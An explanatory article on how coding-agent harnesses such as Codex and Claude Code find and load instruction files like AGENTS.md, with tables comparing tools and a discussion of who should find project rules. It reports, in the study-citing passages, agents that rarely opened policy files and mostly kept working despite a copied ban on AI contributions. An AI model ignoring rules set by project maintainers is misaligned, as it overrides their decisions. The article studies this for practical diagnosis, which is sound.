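# How Coding Agents Find and Load the Rules That Govern Them

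## Where a coding agent's rules are kept and how they reach it

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks described in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* describes Claude Code, the company's agent, as a tool that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. OpenAI's Codex CLI is another coding agent. In *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, Sharma (2026) recalls starting in 2023 with a tool that completed the line being typed, then using chat assistants whose code a person could read before accepting it, and now giving agents tasks that take hours. Sharma says projects began to write their rules down in advance because a developer who no longer reviews each step cannot correct the agent midway.

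Some rules are small conventions, such as two-space indentation. Others concern procedure, such as running the tests before committing or stating in the pull request (a proposed change that maintainers review before merging) that an AI wrote the code. A few projects forbid AI contributions.

### Model, harness and context

A coding agent consists of a model, the neural network that produces text, and a harness, the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and selects the files it receives. The same harness can run different models. For example, *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested the Codex harness with two OpenAI models. It also tested two other harnesses, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.

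The user starts a session by running the harness in a folder, called the launch directory, and typing a request. The harness combines its own standing instructions, the text of any rule files it has found, and the request, and sends them to the model. The model returns either text for the user or a call to a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the result, and sends the longer text back to the model, repeating this loop until the task is done. The text the model receives at each step is its context. Context has a limited length, so the harness cannot deliver the rules by pasting in the whole repository (the project's folder of files, with its history).

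Training gives the model general knowledge and may have included well-known repositories. Yang and colleagues think it likely that the policies they tested were in the training data, but in the runs they examined, this familiarity did not lead to compliance. The model depends on its context for a project's current rules. Anthropic's Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context, so an explanation from an earlier session is lost unless the user or the agent wrote it into a file that the harness loads or the model opens.

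### Four places for a rule

*Instruction files* are text files written for coding agents and kept at a path that a harness reads. The two most common names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. AGENTS.md is a shared format that its website describes as "a README for agents". It is plain Markdown with no required fields, and typically holds build commands, test commands and code style rules. A harness that supports the file automatically adds its text to the context, usually at the start of the session.

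*Ordinary project documents* came first. A README introduces a project, a CONTRIBUTING.md explains how to submit work to it, and a pull-request template is a form for contributors to fill in. People wrote these documents for other people, and many maintainers still put their rules in them, including rules about AI. The template of WordPress, the website software, requires contributors to disclose which AI tools they used, and *Changeset 62049* (desrosj, 2026) added an example disclosure in March. ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies* offers maintainers ready-made texts and advises them to save one as AI_POLICY.md and link to it from CONTRIBUTING.md and the pull-request template. The advice does not mention AGENTS.md. Other rules are kept outside the repository. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) announced a policy for the main repository of the Rust programming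 language, and that policy is a page on a project website. Yang and colleagues class rules on project websites as out of the agent's reach and excluded them from their tests. An agent with web access could fetch such a page, but it would need a reason to look for it.

*The environment* holds rules that work whether or not the model has read them. Permission settings block certain actions. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. A project's automatic checks or required human reviews can stop a change from being merged. Anthropic says that in its own tool, the harness enforces settings whatever the model decides, while instruction files only shape behaviour. The model often learns of an environment rule when a command is refused and the refusal comes back as tool output.

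*The conversation* is the last place. A user can type "don't touch the database code" and the rule is in the context immediately, without a search. By the convention on the AGENTS.md site, an explicit request in chat overrides anything in the file. But the conversation is the least durable of the four places. When a session grows long, the harness may compact it by replacing the full text with a summary, which can omit an instruction that existed only in the conversation. Claude Code re-reads the CLAUDE.md at the project's root from disk after compaction, so Anthropic advises users to move lasting instructions into that file.

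### Discovery, loading and compliance

Outside the environment, a written rule must go through three steps to change what an agent does. The first is discovery, in which the harness or the model finds out that the rule exists and where it is. The second is loading, which puts the rule's text into the context. The third is compliance, in which the agent acts as the rule requires. For an instruction file at a standard path, the harness handles discovery and loading together. For a CONTRIBUTING.md, both normally fall to the model, which has to think to look for the file and then open it.

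Suppose a project requires contributors to disclose AI help, and a user finds that the agent's finished pull request contains no disclosure.

The agent may never have looked at the policy file. Yang and colleagues gave agents no help in 347 runs where no instruction file already contained the relevant rule. The agents opened the policy file in 12 of those runs.

A rule can also be in the right file and fail to load. Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, put an AGENTS.md containing a made-up "canary word" into an otherwise empty folder and asked Claude Code for the word. With telemetry (the reporting of usage data to the vendor) turned off, Claude Code skipped the file without warning. The part of the harness that reads AGENTS.md depended on a switch on Anthropic's servers, and when it could not fetch the switch, it defaulted to "off". Anthropic (2026)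 extended support to sessions without telemetry in its release of 23 September, the date of Szypowicz's post. The test used a made-up word because an agent might write tidy code without having read a rule about it, and the user would then have no sign that the file hadn't loaded.

The model may also have a rule in its context and still not follow it. Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance with CLAUDE.md, especially when instructions are vague or contradict each other, and Sharma points out that nothing in the agent checks afterwards whether it followed the rules. When Yang and colleagues copied a project's ban on AI contributions word for word into AGENTS.md, three of their four agents still never declined the work.

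These failures all leave the user with the same pull request, but they need different fixes. A rule that the agent never found needs to be moved to a better place. A loading failure needs a change to the harness or its configuration, and rewording the rule won't help. A rule that the model read and disregarded may need clearer wording or a check in the environment. Telling these failures apart requires a record of what was in the context. Claude Code's `/context all` command lists the instruction files loaded at launch, and a session log shows which other files the model opened.

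An agent that follows a project's rules has not necessarily loaded them. GPT-5.5 ran the checks that projects required in 23 of 25 unaided runs, but the agents hardly ever opened the policies, so Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's default behaviour.

### The example of llama.cpp

llama.cpp is a widely used open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. Yang and colleagues open their paper with it because its rules on AI are spread over several files. An agent launched in the repository receives the rules on refusing work and handing it back to a human, which are in AGENTS.md. The rules on disclosing AI use and verifying the code are in the contributing guide and the pull-request template. A human contributor usually checks those before submitting. An agent may never open them.

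In the version of AGENTS.md that llama.cpp merged around June 2026, the maintainers refuse pull requests that are wholly or mostly AI-generated, and they order any fully autonomous agent to stop and remove the project from its list of targets. An agent that assists a person must not write the pull-request description or push code without human approval for each action. If the user asks it to open the pull request, it must first wait for the user to acknowledge that automated submissions can lead to a ban.

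An early 2026 copy of llama.cpp's contributing guide, *CONTRIBUTING.md*, requires contributors to disclose how they used AI, review the code thoroughly by hand before submitting, and be ready to explain every line. The project's *pull_request_template.md* from about the same time was a single sentence referring contributors to that guide, but the template has since gained its own rules.

AGENTS.md refers to the other files, so the division between them is not entirely clean. The June version has one line on disclosure, which refers the reader to the template, and near the end it lists the guide and the template among resources to load "as needed" to save context. An earlier version, which llama.cpp used in spring 2026, links to CONTRIBUTING.md four times, though in two of those places the agent is supposed to send the *user* there. An agent with AGENTS.md in its context can therefore find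 the remaining rules, but it has not loaded them. Whether it does depends on the model deciding, while fixing a bug, that it needs a document about contribution procedure.

By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if the project has no CLAUDE.md. In the spring 2026 copy of the repository, llama.cpp's CLAUDE.md is a single sentence ordering the agent to review AGENTS.md before beginning any work. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a CLAUDE.md refers to AGENTS.md in words, the model sees the second file only if it decides to open it. An import line, `@AGENTS.md`, would make the harness load the text itself. In Claude Code, then, even the ban on AI-generated work would not have been in the context until the model opened AGENTS.md, while Codex, which loads that file on its own, would have included the ban from the start. A capable model probably does open the file when the order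 is that blunt, but the maintainers could have used the import line so that loading the rules didn't depend on the model's choice.

### From tool-specific files to AGENTS.md

llama.cpp has such an assortment of files partly because of how the formats developed. At first each tool had its own. Cursor read `.cursorrules`, GitHub Copilot `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, Windsurf `.windsurfrules`, Cline `.clinerules`, and Claude Code CLAUDE.md. Sharma went through the histories of the 100 most-starred repositories on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and found that the earliest instruction file among them was a Copilot file, which Microsoft's VS Code project added in November 2024. A project whose contributors used several tools had to maintain several copies of the same text or accept that some agents would start without it.

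OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August 2025 to give Codex a predictable way to find each project's instructions (OpenAI, 2025). According to the format's website, the teams behind Codex, Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor, and Factory developed it together and kept it separate from the README so that READMEs could stay short and serve human readers. Other vendors soon adopted it. On 28 August 2025, GitHub announced that its Copilot coding agent would read AGENTS.md as well as Copilot's own formats, CLAUDE.md, and Google's GEMINI.md (*Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*).

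On 9 December 2025, OpenAI donated the AGENTS.md format to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new, neutral body under the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI said the donation would keep any single company from controlling the format. The foundation's other initial projects were the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools and data), donated by Anthropic, and the open-source agent goose, donated by the payments company Block. Anthropic co-founded the foundation, but Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md until September 2026.

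llama.cpp's own files followed the same course. llama.cpp's *ci : add copilot-instructions.md*, a change from about August 2025, introduced a file for Copilot alone, with guidance on the project's layout, Python environment and code-checking tools. In a later change llama.cpp cut its agent instructions from 281 lines to 81, replaced the technical guidance with a policy on AI use, and pointed another tool's settings at AGENTS.md. The purpose of the text had changed along with its address. The maintainers first wrote to help agents work on the code, and then to limit what agents did with it.

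A shared file name gives projects a standard place to put their rules, but different harnesses can still read the file at different times. The shared name also doesn't help harnesses find rules that maintainers leave in other documents.

### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence show different things about how rules reach agents. Tool documentation shows what a vendor means its harness to load in a given version. Specifications and published arguments show who their writers think should find a rule, which may not be who actually finds it. Surveys of repositories can show where maintainers write their rules, but not whether any agent read them. Controlled experiments can separate discovery from loading and compliance, but only for the models and harnesses tested. User reports reveal failures that no vendor documented, such as the file that Claude Code skipped for Szypowicz, but give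 little idea of how common they are.

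## What the tools' documentation says is loaded, and when

Every vendor documents which folders its harness searches, which file names it accepts, and what it does when several files match. These searches differ more than you might expect from the shared file name AGENTS.md. Codex finishes its search before the model starts work. Claude Code also searches at launch, but it keeps loading files as the model moves into new folders. The same rule in a subfolder can therefore reach one agent and not the other.

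### Codex searches once

Codex assembles its instructions at the start of each run. In OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, as it stood around May 2026, the steps are these:

1. Codex reads one global file from its home folder, normally `~/.codex`, where a user keeps preferences that apply to every project. It uses AGENTS.override.md if there is one and AGENTS.md otherwise.
2. It finds the project root, which is normally the top folder of the Git repository. If it finds no root, it checks only the launch directory.
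3. It walks down from the root to the launch directory. In each folder on the way it takes at most one file, trying AGENTS.override.md first, then AGENTS.md, then any other names the user has configured.
4. It joins the texts in that order, with the root's text before the launch directory's, and stops adding files once the total reaches 32 KiB (some five thousand words).

An override file replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder but doesn't affect the files in parent folders. OpenAI suggests using a global override for temporary changes and overrides in subfolders for teams that need different rules.

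Codex's size limit tends to remove the most specific rules, which are usually in the files nearest the launch directory. Codex adds the root's text first, then drops or cuts those files when space runs out. One team can therefore lose its rules because another team made the root file longer. OpenAI advises raising the limit with the `project_doc_max_bytes` setting or splitting large files across nested folders. Splitting only helps if some of the pieces are off the path from the root to the launch directory.

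The search also ends at the launch directory. Codex doesn't load instruction files from the folders below it, even when the model later edits code there. This fits poorly with the convention on the AGENTS.md site that the AGENTS.md file closest to the *edited* file takes precedence. According to the same site, OpenAI's main repository had 88 AGENTS.md files at the time of writing. By OpenAI's description, a Codex session started at the top of that repository would load at most one of them. The model can open the others like any other file, but it has to find them itself.

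Several settings change how Codex searches. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex recognises the root by a folder named `.git`, but a user can list other markers. If the user empties the list, Codex ignores everything above the launch directory. The environment variable `CODEX_HOME` changes Codex's home folder and therefore which global file it reads. A repository can have its own settings in `.codex/config.toml`, but Codex reads them only if the user has marked the project as trusted.

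### Claude Code keeps loading during the session

At launch, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the launch directory and every folder above it, up to the top of the file system, whereas Codex stops at the repository root. A CLAUDE.md in the folder where a user keeps all their projects therefore loads for every project in it.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four levels of instruction files in the order they load. The first is a managed CLAUDE.md, which an organisation can install on every machine (on Linux, in `/etc/claude-code/`). The second is the user's own file, `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`. The third is the project's file, CLAUDE.md or `.claude/CLAUDE.md`, which the team shares through version control. The fourth is CLAUDE.local.md, which holds one person's notes on one project, such as preferred test data, and Anthropic advises users to keep it out of version control. Claude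 Code joins the text of all these files. Users can exclude particular files, but not the managed one, with the `claudeMdExcludes` setting. This is useful in a monorepo (one repository holding many projects), where other teams' files would otherwise load too.

Anthropic says Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md on demand, when the model reads, writes or edits a file in that subfolder. Viewing a single file with a shell command such as `cat` counts as reading. A text search across the whole project probably doesn't count under that wording, even if it prints lines from the subfolder.

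On-demand loading can bring in a folder's rules too late for the first write. If the model creates a file in a folder it hasn't read from before, it has already composed the contents by the time the write triggers the loading, so the rules can only affect what it does next. A model that reads neighbouring files before writing will usually have the rules in time.

Claude Code's size limits depend on when a file loads. At launch, it loads files of up to 4 MiB in full and skips anything larger. Few projects will reach that limit, and Anthropic advises staying under 200 lines because longer files use up context and the model follows them less well. Since version 2.1.309, files loaded on demand have been limited to 40,000 characters each for a model with a context of 200,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). For a context of one million tokens, the limit is 150,000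 or 200,000 characters, depending on the model. If a file is longer, the model receives the beginning and a note to read the rest, so it sees the later rules only if it follows the note.

Claude Code also loads notes that the model has written, which Anthropic calls auto memory. If a user tells the agent to remember "always use pnpm, not npm", the agent saves the rule there instead of in CLAUDE.md, unless the user asks for CLAUDE.md. Auto memory stays on one machine, so the user's colleagues don't receive the rule. At the start of each conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index file, whichever is shorter, and the model opens more detailed notes when it needs them.

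A user can give Claude Code access to a second folder with the `--add-dir` option. By default, Claude Code doesn't load that folder's CLAUDE.md, so the agent can edit code there without having received the folder's rules. It loads the file only if the user sets the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_ADDITIONAL_DIRECTORIES_CLAUDE_MD`, and even then it leaves out rules tied to particular file paths.

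The other situation is delegation to a subagent, a second agent with its own context that the first one starts for part of a task. Anthropic says that some subagents start without project instructions. Subagents also don't receive the main conversation's auto memory, except for a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation so far. When an important rule applies to delegated work, it helps to have the rule repeated in the subagent's task.

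### When Claude Code reads AGENTS.md

Until version 2.1.277, the September release that added AGENTS.md support, Anthropic told projects with an AGENTS.md to create a CLAUDE.md that imported it. By default, the harness now loads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md, `.claude/CLAUDE.md` or CLAUDE.local.md in the launch directory or any folder above it. The user's global file, the organisation's managed file and anything in `.claude/rules/` don't count for this check, and they load alongside AGENTS.md.

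If the check finds nothing, Claude Code loads every AGENTS.md in the launch directory and the directories above it. It loads a subfolder's AGENTS.md later, when the model opens a file there with the harness's Read tool, if the subfolder has no CLAUDE.md. Anthropic lists only the Read tool as a trigger for loading a subfolder's AGENTS.md, whereas a write, an edit or a `cat` also triggers loading of a CLAUDE.md. Claude Code never reads AGENTS.override.md, so if a team follows OpenAI's advice and puts its special rules in an override file, Claude Code won't load them.

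The "Project instructions" setting changes the default. When it is set to `claude-md-and-agents-md`, Claude Code reads both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files. The setting works in the user's own settings, a settings file named at launch or an organisation's managed settings. Claude Code ignores it in settings stored in the repository, so an open-source maintainer can't switch it on for contributors. A maintainer can instead commit a CLAUDE.md containing the line `@AGENTS.md`, which works whatever the contributor's version or settings, unless a setting turns off project files altogether.

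### One repository, two agents

An example repository has three documents. The AGENTS.md at the root tells agents to run the linter (a program that checks code for style and common errors) before opening a pull request. A second AGENTS.md, in `services/payments`, requires a separate test command, `make test-payments`, and forbids rotating API keys without notifying the security channel. These rules come from the example in OpenAI's guide, which puts the payments rules in an override file. A CONTRIBUTING.md at the root asks contributors to disclose AI help. The repository has no CLAUDE.md, the user has no global files, and both tools run recent versions with default settings.

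| Situation | Codex loads | Claude Code loads |
|---|---|---|
| Started at the root | Root AGENTS.md | Root AGENTS.md at launch; the payments AGENTS.md once the model opens a file in `services/payments` with the Read tool |
| Started in `services/payments` | Root AGENTS.md, then the payments AGENTS.md | Root AGENTS.md, then the payments AGENTS.md, both at launch |
| User adds CLAUDE.local.md at the root and starts a new session in either folder | The same as before | CLAUDE.local.md only |

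Neither tool loads CONTRIBUTING.md in any of these cases, so the disclosure rule depends on the model opening the file.

If the user starts Codex at the root and asks for a fix to the refund code, Codex loads the linter rule but not the rule about API keys. Starting in `services/payments` removes the difference between the two tools. OpenAI's guide includes a `--cd` option that starts Codex in a named folder, but the user has to know in advance which folder the work will be in, and for many bugs that isn't obvious.

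The CLAUDE.local.md case is worse because the cause is hard to trace. A user who writes down a test address in this private file removes all the team's rules from their own sessions. A colleague won't be able to reproduce the problem, since the file isn't in the repository. Git also lets one person keep several working copies of a repository, called worktrees. A CLAUDE.local.md outside version control exists only in the worktree where the user created it, so the same person can have the team's rules in one worktree and not in another.

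The user can fix this by changing the Project instructions setting so that both kinds of file load. According to Anthropic's description, adding `@AGENTS.md` to CLAUDE.local.md loads the root file but not the payments file, because the check still finds a CLAUDE.local.md above the payments file.

### Imports and written references

The harness expands an import itself, but the model has to open a file that is only mentioned in the text, as in llama.cpp's CLAUDE.md. Claude Code expands an import such as `@CONTRIBUTING.md` both in a CLAUDE.md and in an AGENTS.md that it reads directly. If the file instead contains the sentence "read CONTRIBUTING.md before you open a pull request", the model may fail to follow it when a pull request comes up forty steps later, or may rely on a guess about what such files contain instead of opening it.

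Claude Code ignores an `@` import path inside backticks, so that people can mention a file without importing it. It also ignores a path in quotation marks, and a space in a path needs a backslash before it. Imported files can import others, up to four levels deep. If a project's file imports something from outside the launch directory, Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time, to protect against files that other people commit to a shared project. If the user declines, the import stays off and Claude Code doesn't ask again. Imports don't save context, because the imported text loads together with the file that imports it.

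OpenAI's guide to AGENTS.md describes no import syntax for Codex. When the file grows too large, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends keeping it concise and referring to separate documents for topics such as planning or code review. Those documents are then read only if the model opens them. Adding CONTRIBUTING.md to the alternative file names that Codex accepts would not help in the payments repository, because Codex takes one file per folder and the root already has an AGENTS.md.

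If a maintainer writes `@CONTRIBUTING.md` in AGENTS.md, Claude Code loads the full text of that file, while Codex presumably loads only the literal line. For both tools to load the disclosure rule from the start, the maintainer has to copy it into AGENTS.md and then keep the two copies consistent.

Some projects instead use a symbolic link, a file-system entry that makes CLAUDE.md another name for AGENTS.md. This works well on macOS and Linux, but Git on Windows often checks out the link as an ordinary text file, leaving a one-line CLAUDE.md in place of the instructions. Under the default check, that file would also stop Claude Code from reading the real AGENTS.md. Anthropic recommends the import for any project with Windows users.

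### Rules that wait for a file or a task

A path-scoped rule loads only when the agent works on files that match a pattern. In Claude Code, it is a Markdown file in `.claude/rules/` whose header has a `paths` field with a pattern such as `src/api/**/*.ts`, which matches the TypeScript files under `src/api`. With that pattern, a rule that requires input validation in every API endpoint takes up no context while the agent is fixing the documentation. Rules without a `paths` field load at launch.

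Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and GitHub Copilot have the same mechanism under different field names. Cursor's *Rules* describes a `globs` field in `.mdc` files under `.cursor/rules`, while Copilot uses `applyTo` in `.instructions.md` files. The formats are similar, but a rule copied from one tool to another can fail without an error message. Claude Code ignores every header field except `paths`, so a Cursor rule pasted into `.claude/rules/` as a Markdown file would load in every session. A Claude Code rule copied into Cursor's rules folder as a plain `.md` file would not load at all, because Cursor ignores those files there.

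If Claude Code can't parse a rule's header, it loads the rule as though it had no `paths` field. If only one pattern in the header is invalid, that pattern matches nothing. A maintainer is more likely to notice the first mistake, which only wastes some context, than the second, which keeps the rule from loading for the files that pattern was meant to match.

A skill is a packaged set of instructions for a kind of task. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the Codex harness starts by giving the model only each skill's name, description and file path. Codex loads the full instructions from SKILL.md when the user names the skill or the model judges that its description fits the task.

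The list of skills has its own budget, about 2% of the model's context window. When many skills are installed, Codex first shortens their descriptions, then omits some skills from the list and shows a warning. A shortened description can lose the words that would have matched the task, so OpenAI tells people to put the main use and the trigger words first. Codex looks for a repository's skills in `.agents/skills` in each folder from the launch directory up to the root, so the launch directory also affects which skills it finds.

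Cursor's rules can work the same way. With an "Apply Intelligently" rule, the agent receives the description and loads the text if the rule seems relevant. A rule with no description, no pattern and no always-on flag loads only when the user mentions it by name in the chat.

Anthropic advises moving multi-step procedures out of CLAUDE.md and into skills. This makes sense for a procedure such as preparing a release, because the agent can match the task to the skill's description, but much less for a prohibition. An agent that is about to rotate an API key while fixing something else has little reason to open a skill on payments security, so a rule against rotating keys belongs in a file that loads at launch.

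### How five other tools search

Support for AGENTS.md varies by tool and, for Copilot, by product. Cursor reads the file in the root and in subfolders, and adds in a help article, also titled *Rules*, that it treats CLAUDE.md the same way. According to GitHub's documentation, the Copilot agent that runs on its website searches differently from Copilot CLI, the command-line version.

Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md unless the user configures other file names, according to *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*. A copy of the tool's documentation hosted by Mintlify gives the search order. OpenCode at first accepted CLAUDE.md where it found no AGENTS.md, but version 2 recognises only AGENTS.md. Zed, an editor with an agent, has a ranked list of nine file names.

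| Harness | File names | Where it searches | When it finds several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, `.mdc` files in `.cursor/rules` | Project root; subfolders when the agent works on files there | Merges; the more specific AGENTS.md takes precedence |
| Copilot on GitHub | `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, `.instructions.md` files, AGENTS.md, or a single CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md in the root | AGENTS.md anywhere in the repository | The nearest AGENTS.md takes precedence; repository-wide and path-scoped instructions apply together |
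| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | The same names, also `.claude/CLAUDE.md` | Root down to the launch directory, and folders on the path to a file in use | Merges; no general order of precedence |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md, or names the user sets | Home folder; workspace folders and their parents; then folders that the agent's tools access | Merges |
| OpenCode, version 2 | AGENTS.md | Up from the launch directory; later, from a file or folder the agent reads back up towards it | Adds each nested file once per session |
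| Zed | `.rules`; then the tool-specific files of Cursor (`.cursorrules`), Windsurf, Cline and Copilot; then AGENT.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and finally GEMINI.md | The current project, in the order of the names | Uses the first match only |

Zed ranks AGENTS.md seventh, so if a project switched to AGENTS.md but left an old `.cursorrules` in place, Zed loads only the old rules. Cursor calls `.cursorrules` a legacy format and tells users to delete the file after moving its contents. A Copilot file also stops Zed from loading AGENTS.md, and many projects actively maintain both.

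"Precedence" has two meanings in these documents. In Zed, and in Codex when an override file sits beside an AGENTS.md, the harness picks one text and the model never receives the other. Elsewhere the harness supplies all the texts, and precedence describes how the model should treat a conflict between them. OpenAI writes that files closer to the launch directory override earlier guidance because they come later in the prompt. Cursor applies team, project and user rules in that order but gives the earlier ones precedence, so the position of the text alone can't explain both conventions.

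An earlier version of Anthropic's page gave project rules higher priority than a user's personal rules because they loaded later. Anthropic now writes that neither overrides the other and that the model may follow either one. GitHub likewise defines no general order of priority for Copilot CLI and advises users to avoid conflicts. A harness that merges files probably can't guarantee which of two conflicting rules the model will follow, so a maintainer who needs one to take precedence is better off deleting or rewording the other.

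Most of these tools support imports like Claude Code's, but the restrictions vary. Gemini CLI accepts both relative and absolute paths. Copilot CLI rejects absolute paths and requires the imported file to be inside the repository or, for a user's own files, inside the instructions folder. It expands imports in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md but not in GEMINI.md.

OpenCode addresses the CONTRIBUTING.md problem more directly. Its configuration file has an `instructions` list of further files to load, and OpenCode's example list begins with CONTRIBUTING.md. The list can also include web addresses, so OpenCode could load rules that a project keeps on its website. It skips any page that takes longer than five seconds to load, so a slow server can leave a session without those rules.

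Environment variables alter some of these searches too. Copilot CLI reads extra folders named in `COPILOT_CUSTOM_INSTRUCTIONS_DIRS`. OpenCode version 2 skips a project's AGENTS.md files when `OPENCODE_DISABLE_PROJECT_CONFIG` is set to 1, but still loads the user's global one. A variable like this, if set in a shell profile, affects every later session but isn't recorded in the repository.

### Checking what was loaded

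Documentation can't show that the harness on a particular machine behaves as its vendor intends, and sometimes the documents contradict each other. GitHub's page on Copilot CLI says the tool reads CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, among other files, while GitHub's *Support for different types of custom instructions* lists only AGENTS.md in that category. According to the same support list, Copilot's agent on GitHub reads AGENTS.md, but its code review feature doesn't. Copilot can therefore load a rule from that file when it writes a change but not when it reviews the change.

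Known bugs are another reason to check. When a user asked about the scope of nested files in the Cursor forum thread *Agents.md isolated within a subdirectory is applied to root?*, a reply confirmed the documented behaviour but mentioned a known issue in which nested files don't load when they should. According to Anthropic's documentation, in some cases Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md in the first session after an upgrade from a version that didn't support it.

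Claude Code has the most detailed tools for showing which rules files are loaded. `/context all` lists them, and an interactive session shows a line at the start if the harness loaded an AGENTS.md because it found no CLAUDE.md. Files in subfolders load later, so they don't appear in the `/context` list. When a subfolder's CLAUDE.md loads, the terminal prints a line beginning with "Loaded".

The `/memory` command is useful for finding and editing files, but its list doesn't prove that a file was loaded, because it includes the user and project CLAUDE.md files even when they don't exist yet. Before version 2.1.280, neither command showed an AGENTS.md that Claude Code had read directly, so users could wrongly conclude that its rules weren't loaded.

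To keep a lasting record of which CLAUDE.md and rules files Claude Code loads, when, and why, a user can attach a command to the InstructionsLoaded hook. This is Claude Code's best diagnostic for path-scoped rules and subfolder files, because it matters when those files load. For example, the log can show that the payments rules loaded only after the model had changed the payments code, which a list of loaded files would not show.

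Other tools offer less, though what they offer is often sufficient. Gemini CLI's `/memory show` prints the full combined text, so the user can check the wording as well as the file names. Copilot CLI's `/instructions` lists the files it found and lets the user switch each one off. For Codex, OpenAI refers users to `~/.codex/log/codex-tui.log`, or to the session log if they have enabled one.

OpenAI also suggests asking Codex to summarise its current instructions or list the sources it loaded. This quickly exposes a file that is missing altogether. But the model generates the answer, so it may leave something out, or it may open a file to answer the question and then report it as if it had been loaded from the start. If the answer and the log disagree, the log is better evidence.

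The tools also differ in when an edit takes effect. Codex rebuilds its instructions at the start of each run, and Copilot CLI picks up changes when the user resumes or restarts a session. OpenCode adds a nested AGENTS.md to a session only once, so if a user edits that file after it has loaded, the model keeps using the old text until the user starts a new session.

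## Who is responsible for finding a rule

In the payments repository, neither Codex nor Claude Code loads CONTRIBUTING.md, so an agent can finish a pull request without receiving the project's rule on disclosing AI help. Four parties could prevent this. The maintainers could copy the rule into AGENTS.md. The harness maker could add CONTRIBUTING.md to the files the harness searches for. The model could open the file before writing the pull request, as a careful newcomer to the project would. The user could read the guide and type the rule into the chat. Because any one of these steps would be enough, each party can easily leave the job to the others.

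### The case for each party

Whoever writes a rule knows that it exists before any session starts, but others may not. One edit to AGENTS.md also reaches every contributor whose tool reads that file, whatever model they use. Yang and colleagues therefore advise projects to write disclosure and verification rules into the file that agents read at the start of a session.

Some projects give rule authors written guidance on where to put rules and how long the files can be. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* is a page that people must read before they change the project's AGENTS.md or the guides it links to. Project-wide instructions for agents go in AGENTS.md, and documentation for both people and agents goes in `docs/`. AGENTS.md has to stay under 200 lines and each specialised guide under 300. Authors who exceed a limit must split the file or remove rules rather than condense the wording.

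But a maintainer can't test every harness and setting, and vendors keep changing what their harnesses load. A project that would rather receive no AI contributions may also see little reason to maintain files for AI tools.

A harness maker can change where its harness looks for rules in every project with a single update. The harness will then check the same places each time, whereas a model may not look. OpenCode already lets users add CONTRIBUTING.md to the files it loads. If a vendor loaded CONTRIBUTING.md by default, the file would take up context in every session, including those that never lead to a pull request.

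The harness maker's duty to show what the harness loaded is harder to dispute, since only the harness has an exact record. In the OpenAI forum thread *Transparency in Prompt Construction for Codex*, a user complained that it was unclear which AGENTS.md and SKILL.md files Codex used and how it combined them. The user didn't expect OpenAI to reveal its system prompt (the harness's own standing instructions), but did want to know where Codex inserted it. Without this record, a rule's author can't tell whether the rule is in the right place.

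The best argument for making the model responsible for finding rules is that a rule on pull requests may become relevant forty steps into a session, when the author is absent and the user may be doing something else. A model can also recognise a file that no harness lists by name, such as AI_POLICY.md, or a "Before you submit" heading in a README. It can't rely on general knowledge instead of looking for the rules because, as Yang and colleagues point out, neighbouring projects may have contradictory ones.

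In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects its models to fill in details that an agent's instructions leave open, while carefully controlling side effects. The instruction "Fix this bug and open a pull request" doesn't specify the project's procedure, so looking it up could reasonably count as filling in a detail.

The models that Yang and colleagues tested hardly ever looked for rules. The researchers' explanation is that an agent starts a session with a repository and an issue, and nothing rewards it for reading the contributing guide while fixing the issue. This is plausible, but their experiment measured behaviour, not training, so it can't confirm the explanation.

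The user chooses the tool, the launch directory and the task, and a project can hold the user responsible for the result. llama.cpp, for example, warns that automated submissions can lead to a ban. A regular contributor probably knows the rules already and can repeat them to the agent in a sentence. A first-time contributor may not know that the project has any, and people often delegate a task because they don't want to read the material surrounding it.

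An organisation that deploys agents can do more than a single user, because it can install a managed CLAUDE.md on every machine. But according to Anthropic, a session that a developer starts with CLAUDE.md loading turned off won't load the managed file either.

### How the tools' makers divide the work

The AGENTS.md site leaves most of the work to the file's author. Besides build steps and tests, it recommends including "anything you'd tell a new teammate", such as commit message guidelines and security pitfalls. The site also says that agents "automatically read the nearest file in the directory tree", but doesn't specify whether the harness or the model reads it.

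Whether the harness or the model is responsible for finding a rule depends on the tool. Claude Code's harness reads nested rule files itself. Codex's harness stops at the launch directory, so the remaining files are read only if the model looks for them.

In Codex, the harness and the model share responsibility for finding AGENTS.md files. OpenAI assigned the model its part in the system prompt, where the change *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)* added a short specification of the format. The harness supplies the files from the repository's root down to the launch directory, so the model doesn't need to read those again. When the model works in a subfolder of the launch directory, or in a directory outside it, it must "check for any AGENTS.md files that may be applicable". For every file it changes, it must obey each AGENTS.md whose folder contains that file, and the more deeply nested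 one takes precedence in a conflict.

A Codex session started at the root of the payments repository should therefore still get the rule about API keys, provided the model carries out the check. However, the model is only required to check for files named AGENTS.md, and nothing in the added lines would lead it to read CONTRIBUTING.md.

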